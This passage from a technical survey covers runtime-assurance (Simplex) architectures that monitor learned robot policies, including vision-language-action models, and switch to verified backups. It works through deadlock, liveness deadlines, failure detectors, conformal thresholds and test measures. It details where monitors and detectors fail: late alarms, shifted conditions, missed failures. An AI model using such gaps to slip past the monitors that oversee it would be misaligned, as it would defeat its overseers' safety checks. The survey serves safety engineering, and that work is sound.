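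Online retraining doesn't weaken the Simplex proof, but it makes earlier tests of the policy out of date. An operator who approves a return to the learned policy after watching only the old version knows little about the new one, because learning to avoid one shelf may make the policy worse at approaching another.

### Deadlock after a safe stop

A strict return condition can leave the robot stuck under backup control. In the chattering example, uninterrupted braking from a gap of 0.405 m leaves the robot 0.155 m from the wall, enough room to guarantee the policy at most four free periods. If the return rule requires ten, the robot needs a gap of 0.75 m, and a backup that can only brake cannot widen the gap.

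This is a deadlock because only the policy can move the robot, but it may not act until the robot has moved. The robot stays safe but can't continue its task. To prevent this, SOTER's third condition requires the backup to reach $\phi_{safer}$ eventually.

It is easy to overlook the requirement that the backup bring the system to a state where the policy may resume control. In SOTER's battery module, the backup lands the drone, and the policy may fly again only when the battery is more than 85% charged. Landing does not charge the battery, so the module deadlocks after landing unless the drone lands on a charger or somebody plugs it in. Desai and colleagues describe the module as well-formed, which is true only if the recovery includes charging.

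A lower return threshold would free the wheeled robot, but it would bring back the short bursts of control that the ten-period rule was meant to prevent. Alternatively, the backup can do more than stop. Phan and colleagues' rover brakes, picks a random safe direction, turns and drives that way until the return condition holds or another obstacle forces it to brake again. This gets the rover out of most corners, but slowly. In the runs with a takeover, the backup was in control for an average of 156 steps, or nearly 16 seconds, which is longer than the original policy's average test run.

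The wheeled robot could reverse 0.6 m to reach the ten-period threshold. The backup would then need a rear sensor and a proof that covers reversing, since something may have moved into the space behind the robot. Another option is to verify several simple backups. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, the system can switch backups during a recovery if another one would recover better. For the wheeled robot, a braking backup could avoid the collision, and a slow path-following backup could then make room.

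### Guaranteeing progress

A safety property requires that something bad, such as a collision, never happens, while a liveness property requires that something good, such as reaching the shelf, eventually happens. A monitor can look for the moment when a safety property is violated, but there is no such moment for a liveness property, because the robot might still reach the shelf however long it has been stuck.

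*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) concludes that Simplex is not meant for liveness in general, since its monitor looks only one period ahead. The architecture can handle bounded liveness, which adds a deadline, as in the paper's example of a rover that has to visit a list of targets within a given time.

A deadline turns progress into a safety property, with the remaining time as an extra state variable. Suppose the wheeled robot has 60 seconds to reach a shelf 6 m away, and its backup can follow a verified path there at 0.5 m/s, which takes about 12 seconds. If the robot is still 6 m from the shelf after 48 seconds, the monitor must switch to the backup, even if there are no obstacles nearby. The recoverable set now contains only states from which the backup can reach the shelf in time. A backup that can only brake cannot do this from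 any state in which the robot still has to move towards the shelf, so the monitor cannot guarantee that the robot will meet the deadline.

In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties* (2023), Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues automated the construction for requirements of the form "whenever $\psi$ becomes true, $\varphi$ must become true within time $t$". Their software translates each requirement into a small automaton with a clock and combines it with models of the machine and the backup. It then uses reachability analysis to find a set of states from which the backup meets every deadline. This first set is usually too small, so the software extends it during operation. When the policy's next state lies outside the set, the software tries to prove that the backup would meet every deadline from there. If the proof succeeds, the policy keeps control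 and the software adds the new states to the set.

The test used a simulated racing car that had to leave the kerb at the edge of the track within two time units of touching it. Checking a command took about 10 milliseconds, and extending the set took less than a second. To make each proof useful for later laps, the software tested a box around the new state instead of a single point. With a small box, the backup intervened 123 times in seven and a half laps, and the software extended the set 2,945 times. A box four times as wide cut the extensions to 803 but raised the interventions to 268, because proofs about larger boxes fail more often.

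The guarantee covers only the deadlines that the designers specify. The car's backup steers to the middle of the track and stops, so the car is guaranteed to leave the kerb but not to finish the lap. In the extended version of the paper, *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (2025), the software also repairs the backup. When the backup would fail from some state, the software searches for a short sequence of commands that leads back to the known set, verifies the sequence and adds it to the backup. Ten simulated laps with repair took 4 hours to compute on one track and 18 hours on another, so the paper recommends making the repairs before deployment.

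Their experiments with two connected water tanks show that a deadline can be guaranteed even when the policy is bad. If the level in one tank fell below 0.12 m, it had to reach 0.3 m within 30 time units. A controller that never added water let the level fall, the backup stepped in at the last moment it could still meet the deadline, and then the cycle repeated. A controller that constantly added water switched rapidly back and forth with the backup when the tanks were nearly full.

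*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues, aims for progress without a deadline. Ordinary model predictive shielding hands over to a backup that knows nothing about the task. The dynamic version looks for a recovery that also helps with the task:

1. The policy proposes a command. If the backup could recover from the resulting state, the robot executes the command.
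2. If not, a planner searches for a sequence of five actions. The backup must be able to recover from every state along the way.
3. Among the sequences that pass, the planner prefers the one with the highest predicted reward, including the policy's own estimate of what happens after the fifth action.
4. The robot executes only the first action, and the policy makes a new proposal in the next period.
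5. If the planner finds nothing, the ordinary backup acts.

When a post blocks the robot's path, the planner can steer the robot around it instead of stopping. Even a poor plan is safe, because every planned state is recoverable. The policy also learns from each intervention, since the training data include both its rejected command, with a large penalty, and the planner's action, with the reward it earned. This avoids the weakness of training on the planner's replacement actions alone.

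In the hardest simulated test, the robot had to pass through moving gaps in two rotating circular walls. With ordinary shielding, the backup repeatedly pushed the robot back from the first gap, and in one version of the test it intervened 240 times per run. With the planner, the backup intervened 24 times and the robot usually reached the goal. Across all eight tests with moving obstacles, the backup intervened an average of 124 times per run with ordinary shielding and 25 times with the planner. With ordinary shielding, interventions often became more frequent as training continued, because the policy explored less and kept trying the direct route.

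Banerjee and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the reward lost through the planner's choices. The bound shrinks in proportion to $\gamma^n$, where $n$ is the number of planned steps and $\gamma$ is the discount that the policy applies to future rewards. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, planning five steps ahead instead of one lowers the bound by only 4%, so the main evidence for the method comes from its experiments, which used a perfect model with no random disturbances. Planning took 0.4 seconds per step, four times the wheeled robot's control period, although faster software would shorten this and the ordinary backup could act in the meantime.

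### When the policy repeats its mistake

If the backup moves the robot to a state where the policy can resume control, the policy may simply repeat the behavior that triggered the switch. Suppose the wheeled robot's backup reverses at up to 0.5 m/s until the robot is 0.8 m from the wall, and the policy always accelerates towards the wall. The policy drives for one second before the monitor intervenes. The backup then takes half a second to stop the robot, 5 cm from the wall, and just under two seconds to reverse to 0.8 m. The cycle repeats every 3.4 seconds, or nearly 1,070 times an hour.

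Every cycle obeys the safety rule and gives the policy its ten guaranteed periods. But if each takeover independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing, the robot has a 57% chance of hitting the wall in an eight-hour shift. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) addresses the same repeated switching in a proof. It is easier to prove that a manoeuvre ends correctly if it ends than to prove that it ends at all. Proving that it ends requires ruling out endless alternation between the controllers, and the paper gives two designs that do so.

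The simplest remedy is a retry limit. After three failed attempts, for example, the robot could try another route, and if that fails, stop and call for help. Retrying is worthwhile when something changes between attempts. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success because people keep moving around, at least one of three attempts will succeed 87.5% of the time. But a deterministic policy that faces the same wall from the same position will do the same thing every time. Changing its input can help, as when the gatekeeper quadrotor placed a virtual obstacle on each rejected path so that its planner would choose another.

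The counter should reset only when the robot has made progress, such as passing the obstacle or getting closer to the shelf than it has been before. If it reset after one second of normal driving, it would never reach three in the example above, because the policy drives for a full second in every cycle.

*Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (2026) builds a progress requirement into the return condition. The system keeps a number that measures how far the robot is from its goal. Each policy command that the monitor accepts must reduce this number, and a rejected command can raise it by at most a known amount $\Delta$. The backup must then lower it by at least $\delta$, which is larger than $\Delta$, before the policy may return. Each round of intervention and return therefore ends closer to the goal than the last. If the number starts at 5,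 $\Delta$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.3, each round lowers it by at least 0.2, so at most about 25 rounds are possible.

The theorem guarantees that the robot switches controllers a finite number of times and reaches the goal in finite time, whatever mistakes the policy makes. It requires a verified backup that can itself make progress towards the goal from wherever the policy leaves the robot. For the robot at the wall, somebody would have to verify a slow controller that can steer it to the shelf.

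### The handover itself

Even a well-timed return can cause problems in the first few periods, most visibly a jump in the command. For example, the backup may be holding the robot still when the policy commands full acceleration. *Dynamic-Weighted Simplex Strategy for Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* describes a classic switch as changing the weights on the two controllers' commands from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1. On a return, the software can shift these weights gradually. Over five periods, the robot's acceleration would rise from zero to 1 m/s² in steps of 0.2. If the return condition has guaranteed at least five free periods, every permitted command is safe during that time, including the mixtures. A switch to the backup can't be this gradual without a larger safety margin.

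The low-level controller that turns a requested speed into motor commands can make those commands jump when the policy regains control. Many such controllers accumulate past speed errors so that they push harder the longer the robot is too slow. Suppose the policy keeps requesting 1 m/s while the backup holds the robot still for two seconds. If the speed controller keeps running, it accumulates an error of 2 m, and with a gain of 0.5 per second squared it adds 1 m/s² to its first command once the policy is back in control. Engineers prevent this by freezing the accumulated error during the takeover, or by setting it so that the first new command matches the backup's last one.

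If a policy has memory, that memory should also be accurate when the policy regains control. Many networks keep an internal summary of recent measurements or take their last few commands as input. In SOTER, the inactive controller keeps running with its output disabled, so its memory stays current. But a policy running this way may record commands that the robot never executed. If it commanded an acceleration of 1 m/s² for half a second while the backup braked at 2 m/s², a speed estimate based on the policy's commands would be wrong by 1.5 m/s. The software should therefore feed the policy the commands that actually reached the motors.

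A policy with memory may never have been trained on a history that includes a sudden takeover, since few training runs contain one. Clearing the memory avoids this problem but discards useful information, such as the location of a person who has just walked behind a shelf. A compromise is to clear the memory after the robot has stopped, then feed the policy observations for a second or two before it regains control.

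Finally, the software has to discard actions planned before the switch. Some policies produce commands in batches. If the backup takes over after the fourth command in a batch of 16, the remaining 12 were planned for a robot still moving at 1 m/s. The monitor would still test each one, so resuming them would probably cause a pointless movement or another takeover rather than a collision. A slow policy network can cause the same problem by delivering a command computed from an old image. The software can label each command with the time of the measurement it was based on and reject any based on measurements from before the return. If the policy was retrained during the takeover, its memory should also be reset, because the old network produced it.

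## Deciding to switch when the policy works from images and language

Many of the policies that produce commands in batches are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA builds on a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. It receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the pan in the sink", and outputs a block of movements for the robot. It can attempt tasks it wasn't trained on, but often fails at them. *SAFE* (2025), which introduces a failure detector for such policies, puts their success rate at up to 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on unfamiliar ones.

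A monitor for a VLA often can't measure the state it needs. The wheeled robot's monitor needs only distance and speed, which sensors measure. But when an arm lifts an open bag of sweets, no sensor measures where the sweets are inside the bag, so the monitor has no measured state to compare with a recoverable set.

Some hazards also depend on what an object is. A hot pan has the same shape as a cold one, so a collision check treats them alike. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone whose flight controller can land on a pad covered in burning debris, but shouldn't.

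If a thermal camera measures the pan's temperature, engineers can add that reading to the state and write an ordinary safety function. Without such a sensor, the monitor has to rely on another network to recognise that the pan is hot, and the safety proof doesn't cover that network's mistakes.

### Checking a block of actions

A block of actions makes one part of monitoring easier because it is a short plan, which the monitor can simulate as gatekeeper does.

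Suppose the wheeled robot is 0.90 m from the wall, moving at 1 m/s, and its policy outputs a block of ten commands to hold that speed, one per control period. The monitor simulates the block and checks after each command whether the backup could still stop the robot before the wall. Stopping from 1 m/s takes 0.25 m. The robot would be 0.30 m from the wall after six commands and 0.20 m away after seven, so the monitor approves the first six, followed by braking. If the last five commands in the block brake at 1.5 m/s² instead, the whole block passes, because the robot ends 0.0875 m from the wall at only 0.25 m/s.

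The monitor still has to repeat the check in every period, because the surroundings may change before the block ends. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes giving each block a "validity lease". Once the lease expires, the robot may not use the block unless the monitor checks it again. For example, if the check leaves a margin of 0.30 m around people, and people walk at up to 1.5 m/s, the lease should expire 0.2 seconds after the camera took the image.

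A lease doesn't help if the camera keeps sending an old image with a new time stamp. *ActFovea* (2026) addresses this by comparing the motion in the images with the motion of the robot's joints. If the arm has moved but the picture hasn't changed, there is a fault. In tests that replayed frozen images to the policy, the system triggered a safe-failure procedure in every trial.

When a block of actions fails the check, the system can correct it instead of switching to a backup. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for VLAs, includes a filter that adjusts all the actions in a block together. In one example, the filter leads the gripper around a bottle and the robot still completes its task. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) encloses the gripper and each object in an ellipsoid and changes the action only as much as needed to keep them apart. If no safe action exists, the robot makes an emergency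 stop. Keeping the ellipsoids apart protects the gripper but not the arm's elbow, and it doesn't by itself establish that the arm has room to stop.

Correcting a block of actions may take the robot into situations that the policy never saw in its training demonstrations, as *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) points out. That paper trains the policy on more varied demonstrations to address this. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) instead keeps the robot on the policy's planned path and changes only its speed. Earlier filters of this kind accepted a single goal position at which the robot had to stop, so with a block of actions the robot either stopped at every point or skipped the points in between.

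*Pre-VLA* (2026) uses a learned verifier to check each block of actions before the robot carries it out, and can have the policy generate another. This works best when the policy is doing well. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of good blocks and 10% of bad ones. If half of the policy's blocks are good, 10% of the accepted blocks are bad. If the policy is doing poorly and only 5% of its blocks are good, 68% of the accepted blocks are bad. The system should therefore limit the number of attempts before switching to the backup.

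### An early learned switch

Before vision-language-action models (VLAs) existed, engineers were training neural networks and simpler models to decide when to switch controllers. Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a six-rotor drone that had to stay inside an air corridor in random winds. The drone's backup turned off the rotors and opened a parachute, so the switch was permanent. Without a backup, the drone left the corridor in about a quarter of flights.

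The learning system received a penalty of 1 if the drone left the corridor and a smaller penalty $\alpha$ if it opened the parachute. The value of $\alpha$ effectively sets the switching threshold. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, opening the parachute is worthwhile roughly when the chance of leaving the corridor exceeds 20%. A Simplex monitor instead switches whenever the next state might be unrecoverable, even if the chance is small.

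Training was difficult because reinforcement learning has to try actions at random. If the system makes a random choice in 1% of steps, and half of those choices open the parachute, a flight of 1,000 steps has a 99% chance of ending early, so training would include almost no completed flights. Lazarus and colleagues therefore started training with flights controlled by a simple rule, which opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the corridor's edge.

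The learned switch consistently outperformed that rule, using only a weighted sum of the drone's distances to the edges, its velocity, the wind and whether the parachute was open. Lazarus and colleagues avoided neural networks because they wanted a switch that engineers could inspect and verify. A weighted sum of camera pixels would do little to spot a slipping grip, so the detectors for image-based policies are harder to inspect and verify.

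### Detecting that the policy is failing

The detector in *SAFE* reads the VLA's internal activations, the numbers that its last layer produces before they become actions. The idea is that these activations look similar when the policy is failing, even in different tasks. A small network turns them into a failure score. In one version, it gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values as the task proceeds:

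$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma(g(e_\tau)),$$

where $e_\tau$ is the vector of activations at step $\tau$, $g$ is the small network and $\sigma$ squeezes its output into the range from 0 to 1. The training data are complete runs labelled as successes or failures, so nobody has to mark the moment when each failure began. The calculation adds less than a millisecond to each step.

The table shows how well this version separated failures from successes. Each number is the percent chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random scoring would give 50.

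| Policy and test | Tasks used in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulated LIBERO tasks | 73 | 73 |
| π0-FAST, simulated LIBERO tasks | 90 | 80 |
| π0, simulated LIBERO tasks | 74 | 73 |
| Reproduction of π0, simulated SimplerEnv tasks | 90 | 85 |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | 87 | 64 |

The last row matters most for a real robot. The Franka arm performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer and unfolding a cloth, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each. In each data split, the detector trained on ten tasks and was tested on the other three. The score of 64 was the best of any method tested on this data, but it is too low to rely on for safety. *SAFE* suggests that real failures were too varied to produce similar activations.

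A detector that reads the policy's activations also becomes out of date when engineers retrain the policy, because the same situation may then produce different activations.

Collecting failures can be expensive or dangerous. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore train their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successes. They tested several scores, most of which measure how unfamiliar the situation is. For the most consistent one, a network $f$ learns to map observations from successful demonstrations to random noise with a known distribution. The detector computes

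$$Z=O+f(O,0),\qquad \text{score}=\lVert Z\rVert^2,$$

where $O$ is the current observation, made up of image features and the robot's joint positions. A familiar observation should give a typical noise value near zero, while an unfamiliar one tends to give a larger value.

Xu and colleagues tested policies that imitate demonstrations, both in simulation and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and cleaned up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures the detector catches and the share of successes it does not flag. With the best detection score picked for each test, balanced accuracy averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the robot. These figures somewhat overstate what an engineer could expect, because the engineer has to choose one score before knowing which will do best. A balanced accuracy of 74% could mean missing 26% of failures and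 raising a false alarm in 26% of successful runs.

The detector needed about 0.04 seconds per step. An earlier method, STAC, took 1.45 seconds per step to sample 256 blocks of actions and check whether they agreed with the previous samples. A robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 1.45 m in that time.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

Both detectors use conformal prediction to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm. The method sets the threshold from the scores of past successful runs, without assuming that the scores follow any particular distribution.

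Suppose engineers record nine successful runs and note the highest score in each. In order, the scores are 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9 and 2.7. They are willing to accept a false alarm in 20% of successful runs. With $n$ runs and an acceptable rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil,$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k$ is $10\times0.8=8$, so the threshold is the eighth score, 1.9.

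If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to fall into any of the ten positions below, between and above the existing nine. Two of those positions are above 1.9, so the chance of a false alarm is 2 in 10.

A score may normally rise during a task, so a fixed threshold would be too strict at the end or too loose at the beginning. The detectors therefore use a threshold that changes with time. Xu and colleagues split the successful runs into two groups. From the first group, they compute the average score $\mu_t$ at each moment and a scale $s_t$ for the normal variation around it. For each run in the second group, they find the largest value of $(\text{score}-\mu_t)/s_t$, then use the conformal rule to choose $h$ from these values. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds $\mu_t+h s_t$. The false alarm rate applies to a whole run,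 regardless of its length.

Guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 5% takes at least 19 runs, because with fewer, $k$ is larger than $n$. Several of Xu and colleagues' robot tests used only 12 to 18 runs to set $h$, although the target was 5%. With 12 runs, even a threshold at the highest recorded value guarantees only that the rate is at most 1 in 13, or 7.7%.

The guarantee also holds only on average over all the sets of runs the engineers might have recorded. With nine runs and a 20% target, there is about a one in five chance that their threshold has a false alarm rate above 30%.

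More importantly, the guarantee covers only false alarms, not missed failures. A detector with random scores would satisfy the guarantee but catch only about 20% of failures.

Even if a detector catches 80% of failures, the chance that the robot will fail after an alarm can be much lower. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail and the detector catches 40 of them. If it also raises an alarm in 20% of the 950 successful runs, it produces 190 false alarms, so 40 of the 230 alarms, or 17%, are real.

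The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. If dimmer lighting added 0.6 to every score in the example, four of the nine successful runs would exceed 1.9, so the false alarm rate would be about 44% instead of 20%. A change that lowered the scores would cause fewer false alarms but could leave more failures undetected.

Both detectors were less reliable when conditions differed from those used to set their thresholds. In *SAFE*, false alarms exceeded the target rate on three of five benchmarks because the researchers set the thresholds on familiar tasks and tested them on new ones. Xu and colleagues changed the conditions for their two-armed robot by crumpling the towel and adding a blue spatula, or by replacing a white or grey towel with a green one. With the original thresholds, most detectors performed worse, and some flagged nearly every successful run. Resetting the threshold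 using successful runs from the new conditions helped, but a deployed robot would first have to recognise that conditions had changed and then succeed several times without a reliable detector.

Some of these false alarms may be useful. Xu and colleagues note that successful runs in the new conditions were often slow or jerky. A person watching might have wanted to intervene too.

### Safety values in a learned model of the world

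A failure detector estimates whether the policy will complete its task, but a Simplex monitor has to determine whether the robot can still avoid harm if another controller takes over. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) try to estimate this from images.

Their method starts with a world model, a network that compresses the camera images into a list of numbers $z$, called a latent state, and predicts how an action will change it. A second network learns from labelled images to produce a value $\ell(z)$, which is negative when a failure is visible, such as sweets on the table. The safety value then has the same form as the Hamilton–Jacobi value for a measured state:

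$$V(z)=\min\left\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\right\},$$

where $z'$ is the predicted state after action $a$. If $V$ is negative, the model predicts that a failure will occur whatever the robot does. The latent states have far too many dimensions for a grid, so reinforcement learning approximates $V$ inside the world model. It also produces a backup policy that tries to keep $V$ as high as possible.

In one simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red blocks without knocking them over. In one 28-step sequence that ended with the red blocks on the table, the failure classifier detected the failure only in the last image. The safety value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip.

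A warning fourteen steps ahead comes too late, because by then no action can save the blocks. The monitor therefore predicts the state after the proposed action and switches to the backup if that state's value is 0.4 or less. Nakamura and colleagues chose this threshold by hand to allow for errors and delays, so it has no conformal guarantee.

With the monitor and backup, a red block fell in 20% of runs, down from 36%, and the robot succeeded safely in 80%, up from 64%. The world model in this test predicts several possible outcomes, and the method averages their values, which can hide a serious risk. If two equally likely outcomes have values of −0.2 and 1.2, their average is 0.5, so the monitor accepts an action with an even chance of failure. Nakamura and colleagues mention using the worst of several sampled outcomes as a more cautious alternative.

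They also tested the method on a simulated car avoiding an obstacle, for which they could compute the exact answer. The image-based monitor classified about 1.4% of the unsafe states as safe. The learned backup avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 recoverable starting states.

In the hardware test, a Franka arm lifted an open bag of Skittles. The world model learned from 1,300 recorded runs, including 150 in which people deliberately spilled the sweets. Nakamura and colleagues then trained a bad policy to imitate people who lifted the bag from the wrong end while the opening was secretly sealed. Without the monitor, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the monitor, four runs had spills, three of which involved a single sweet. A good policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the monitor.

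The method still worked with a Skittles bag of a different colour or a black cloth over the table. It failed with bags of Classic and Peanut M&Ms, which were stiffer. With the Classic bag, the backup began to intervene before the sweets spilled but couldn't prevent the spill. The world model had learned how a Skittles bag moves, and the M&Ms bags probably moved differently.

Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal safety guarantee, because the world model, the failure classifier and the safety value can all be wrong. The world model's training data also has to include some failures. Spilling sweets 150 times does little harm, but few companies would collect failures this way for a task such as lifting patients, where each failure could injure someone.

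### Waiting for a language model's answer

A language model can recognise hazards that nobody anticipated, but it may take seconds to respond. AESOP, a system from Sinha and colleagues, uses a language model and allows for this delay.

The designers first specify several recovery regions, such as an alternative landing site and a place to hover. A planner and two language models then work together:

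1. In every period, the planner computes a normal path to the goal and a recovery path to each available region. All paths begin with the same command.
2. The recovery paths also share all their commands for the next $K$ periods, where $K$ is the longest time that the slow language model may take to answer.
3. A fast detector compares a description of the current scene with descriptions from past normal operation. If nothing similar is on record, it raises an alarm.
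4. The alarm sends a question to the slow model, which decides whether to continue the task or go to one of the recovery regions.
5. While waiting, the robot may continue towards its goal only in ways that keep every recovery region on the list within reach.
6. When the answer arrives, the robot resumes its task or follows the chosen recovery path.

Suppose the wheeled robot is moving at 2 m/s when its camera detects an unfamiliar object 3 m ahead. It could stop in front of the object or turn into a side aisle 1.5 m ahead, and the language model needs 1.5 seconds to choose. If the robot holds its speed, it reaches the object just as the answer arrives. If it brakes at 1 m/s², it has travelled only 1.9 m by then, short of the object but past the aisle. If it brakes at 1.5 m/s², it stops after 1.33 m and can still take either option.

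The planner therefore has to account for the delay before it commits to a path. Sinha and colleagues simulated a delivery drone in 500 scenarios. With AESOP, the drone always reached the region that the language model chose. An otherwise similar planner that ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of scenarios, and one that looked for a recovery path only after the hazard was confirmed succeeded in 15%.

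The simulation assumed a delay of at most 1.5 seconds. When Sinha and colleagues measured the delays for their physical drone, GPT-3.5 took 3.1 seconds on average and GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds when asked to reason step by step. At the simulated drone's average speed of 2.5 m/s, a drone would fly 7.8 m and 47 m during these delays. Newer models may respond faster, but the planner still needs an upper limit on the delay, which an average doesn't provide.

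Sinha and colleagues prove that the drone stays within its ordinary flight limits and reaches the chosen region within a fixed time, provided that the answer arrives within $K$ periods. If the answer arrives later, the recovery paths may diverge before it determines which one to take. A designer could specify a default region, but Sinha and colleagues leave late answers to future work. A wheeled robot can stop and wait for a late answer, but a hovering drone can wait only as long as its battery lasts.

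The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the language model chooses correctly. In text descriptions of air taxi flights, GPT-4 called for a recovery in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones. The fast detector can miss hazards too. In simulated driving scenes, a version with a small language model caught 69% of anomalies and one with a larger model caught 95%, both with false alarms in 5% of normal scenes. The larger model raises alarms later, however, because it took 0.32 seconds per scene on the drone's computer, compared with 0.03 seconds for the small one.

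The fast detector's threshold lets 95% of past normal observations pass. This rate applies to each observation, so at ten observations a second, the detector would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. These alarms would probably come in clusters because successive images are similar. AESOP can tolerate more false alarms than a system that lands at every alarm, because the language model can let the drone continue.

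In the hardware demonstration, a drone had to land on a red box. It landed on a blue box when another drone was already on the red one, and went to a holding area when both were occupied. When the researchers put an unfamiliar keyboard on the ground nearby, the fast detector raised an alarm, but the language model correctly let the drone land on the red box. The planner and fast detector ran on board, while the slower language model ran in the cloud.

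### When an accurate alarm comes too late

An alarm can be correct but come too late to prevent a collision. If a detector warns 0.4 seconds before the wheeled robot would hit the wall at 2 m/s, the usual accuracy measures count the warning as a success, although the robot no longer has room to stop. The alarm has to come at least 0.5 seconds before the collision, plus the time the system takes to compute it and apply the brakes.

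Researchers rarely measure warning time against this last recoverable moment. Xu and colleagues, for example, compare warning time with the length of a successful run. By that standard, a detector is fast if it raises an alarm before the robot would normally have finished, even if the robot dropped its load much earlier. In their examples, the alarm often came as the failure happened, such as when a part slipped out of the gripper or two arms dropped a hammer during a handover. After an alarm that late, the robot may be able to pick up a metal part and try again, but it can't recover if it has dropped and broken a glass.

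*SAFE* makes a more relevant comparison, between the detector's alarms and the points at which people watching recordings of failed runs said they would have intervened. The detector often raised its alarm earlier. With π0-FAST on the simulated LIBERO tasks, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first step. The robot had hardly moved by then, so the detector was probably recognising a difficult task or starting position. Such an early alarm could be valuable, because the robot can decline the task while it is still safe. However, the people's marks don't show when recovery was last possible. If a robot froze or kept missing an object, they waited a few seconds or several attempts before marking a failure.

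Nakamura and colleagues' safety value is the closest to what a Simplex monitor needs, because it estimates whether any action can still prevent the failure. The Classic M&Ms test shows that this estimate can also come too late when the world model is wrong.

The robot also needs a way to respond to an alarm. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) notes that SAFE only detects failures, and adds a recovery method to an existing VLA without retraining it. Backtracking can help after a missed grasp, but it can't undo a spill.

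Engineers can add learned alarms to a Simplex system without weakening its proof, as long as the alarms can only cause extra switches to the backup. From a recoverable state, an unnecessary switch wastes time but doesn't endanger the robot. If the ordinary switching condition fails, the monitor must still switch, even when the learned detector raises no alarm.

The backup may not protect against hazards that the model leaves out. An emergency stop that keeps an arm from hitting a shelf may shake sweets out of the bag it is carrying. Designers can also change the task so that a late alarm does less harm. A glass that slips from a gripper 50 cm above the table lands at 3.1 m/s, but from 2 cm it lands at 0.6 m/s. The system can easily check a height limit for fragile loads without a camera, though it still has to know that the load is fragile.

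## Testing and measuring a switching system

Designers can always reduce collisions by making the backup take over more often, but the robot then gets less done. If a test reports only the violation rate, a robot that keeps its brakes on for a whole shift gets the best possible result, a rate of zero.

### Six measures to report together

Each measure in the table has a trivial way to look good, so a test report needs all six.

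| Measure | Definition | How it can mislead on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | Times the robot leaves the safe set, per hour and per kilometre, with the speed of any impact | A parked robot has none |
| Share of time under the backup | Time with the backup in control, divided by total operating time | It is zero if the monitor is broken |
| Unnecessary switches | Takeovers after which the policy would have stayed safe if left in control | A monitor that never intervenes has none |
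| Switches per minute | Changes of controller in either direction | A permanent switch-off counts only once |
| Time until return | Time from a takeover until the policy regains control | Chattering makes it very short |
| Task success | Share of attempted tasks finished within the time allowed | A reckless robot may finish most of them |

Unnecessary switches are the hardest to count because the log doesn't show what the policy would have done next. Engineers can estimate what it would have done by restarting a simulation from the logged state with the policy in control. In the earlier example, the simulated policy would brake smoothly and stop 2 cm from the shelf, so engineers would count the takeover at 10 cm as unnecessary.

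The average time until return covers only completed takeovers, so the report should list unfinished ones separately. If nine takeovers last two seconds each and the tenth leaves the robot stuck, the average is still two seconds.

If a system has no violations in $n$ independent runs, its true violation rate could be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. A hundred runs without a violation are therefore compatible with a violation in about 3% of runs. Showing at the same confidence that a robot collides less than once in 1,000 hours takes about 3,000 hours without a collision.

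The share of time spent under the backup can show that a system is safe only because its policy hardly acts. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trains policies to choose both a command and how long to hold it. In one variant, the holding time was fixed and the policy chose only the command. On a simulated pendulum, the monitor intervened in 80.6% of this variant's steps, and the system behaved like an ordinary linear controller.

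### SOTER's drone experiments

The long SOTER simulation shows why the measures should be reported together. The unverified controllers were almost always in control, with only about one takeover an hour, but the drone crashed 34 times in 104 hours, or about once every three hours and 44 km.

Desai and colleagues describe the 109 takeovers as cases in which a backup avoided a potential failure. The backup failed in 24% of emergencies if the 34 crashes were in addition to these takeovers, or 31% if they were among them. The scheduling delay described earlier caused every crash.

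The test conditions were otherwise easy. The drone flew between random points in a simulated city with no wind, and every obstacle was stationary and already on its map. The simulation ran the drone's real autopilot firmware, but ordinary operating-system timers scheduled the controllers. Desai and colleagues did not repeat the 104 hours with a real-time operating system. They also did not fly a matching 104 hours without the monitor, so the results don't show how many crashes it prevented.

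They tested the route planner by adding bugs that made some routes pass through obstacles. This is a better test than waiting for a good planner to fail, although they do not say how many bad routes the monitor caught. They also flew the software on a real drone, but all the counts above come from simulation.

### Comparing four methods on spacecraft docking

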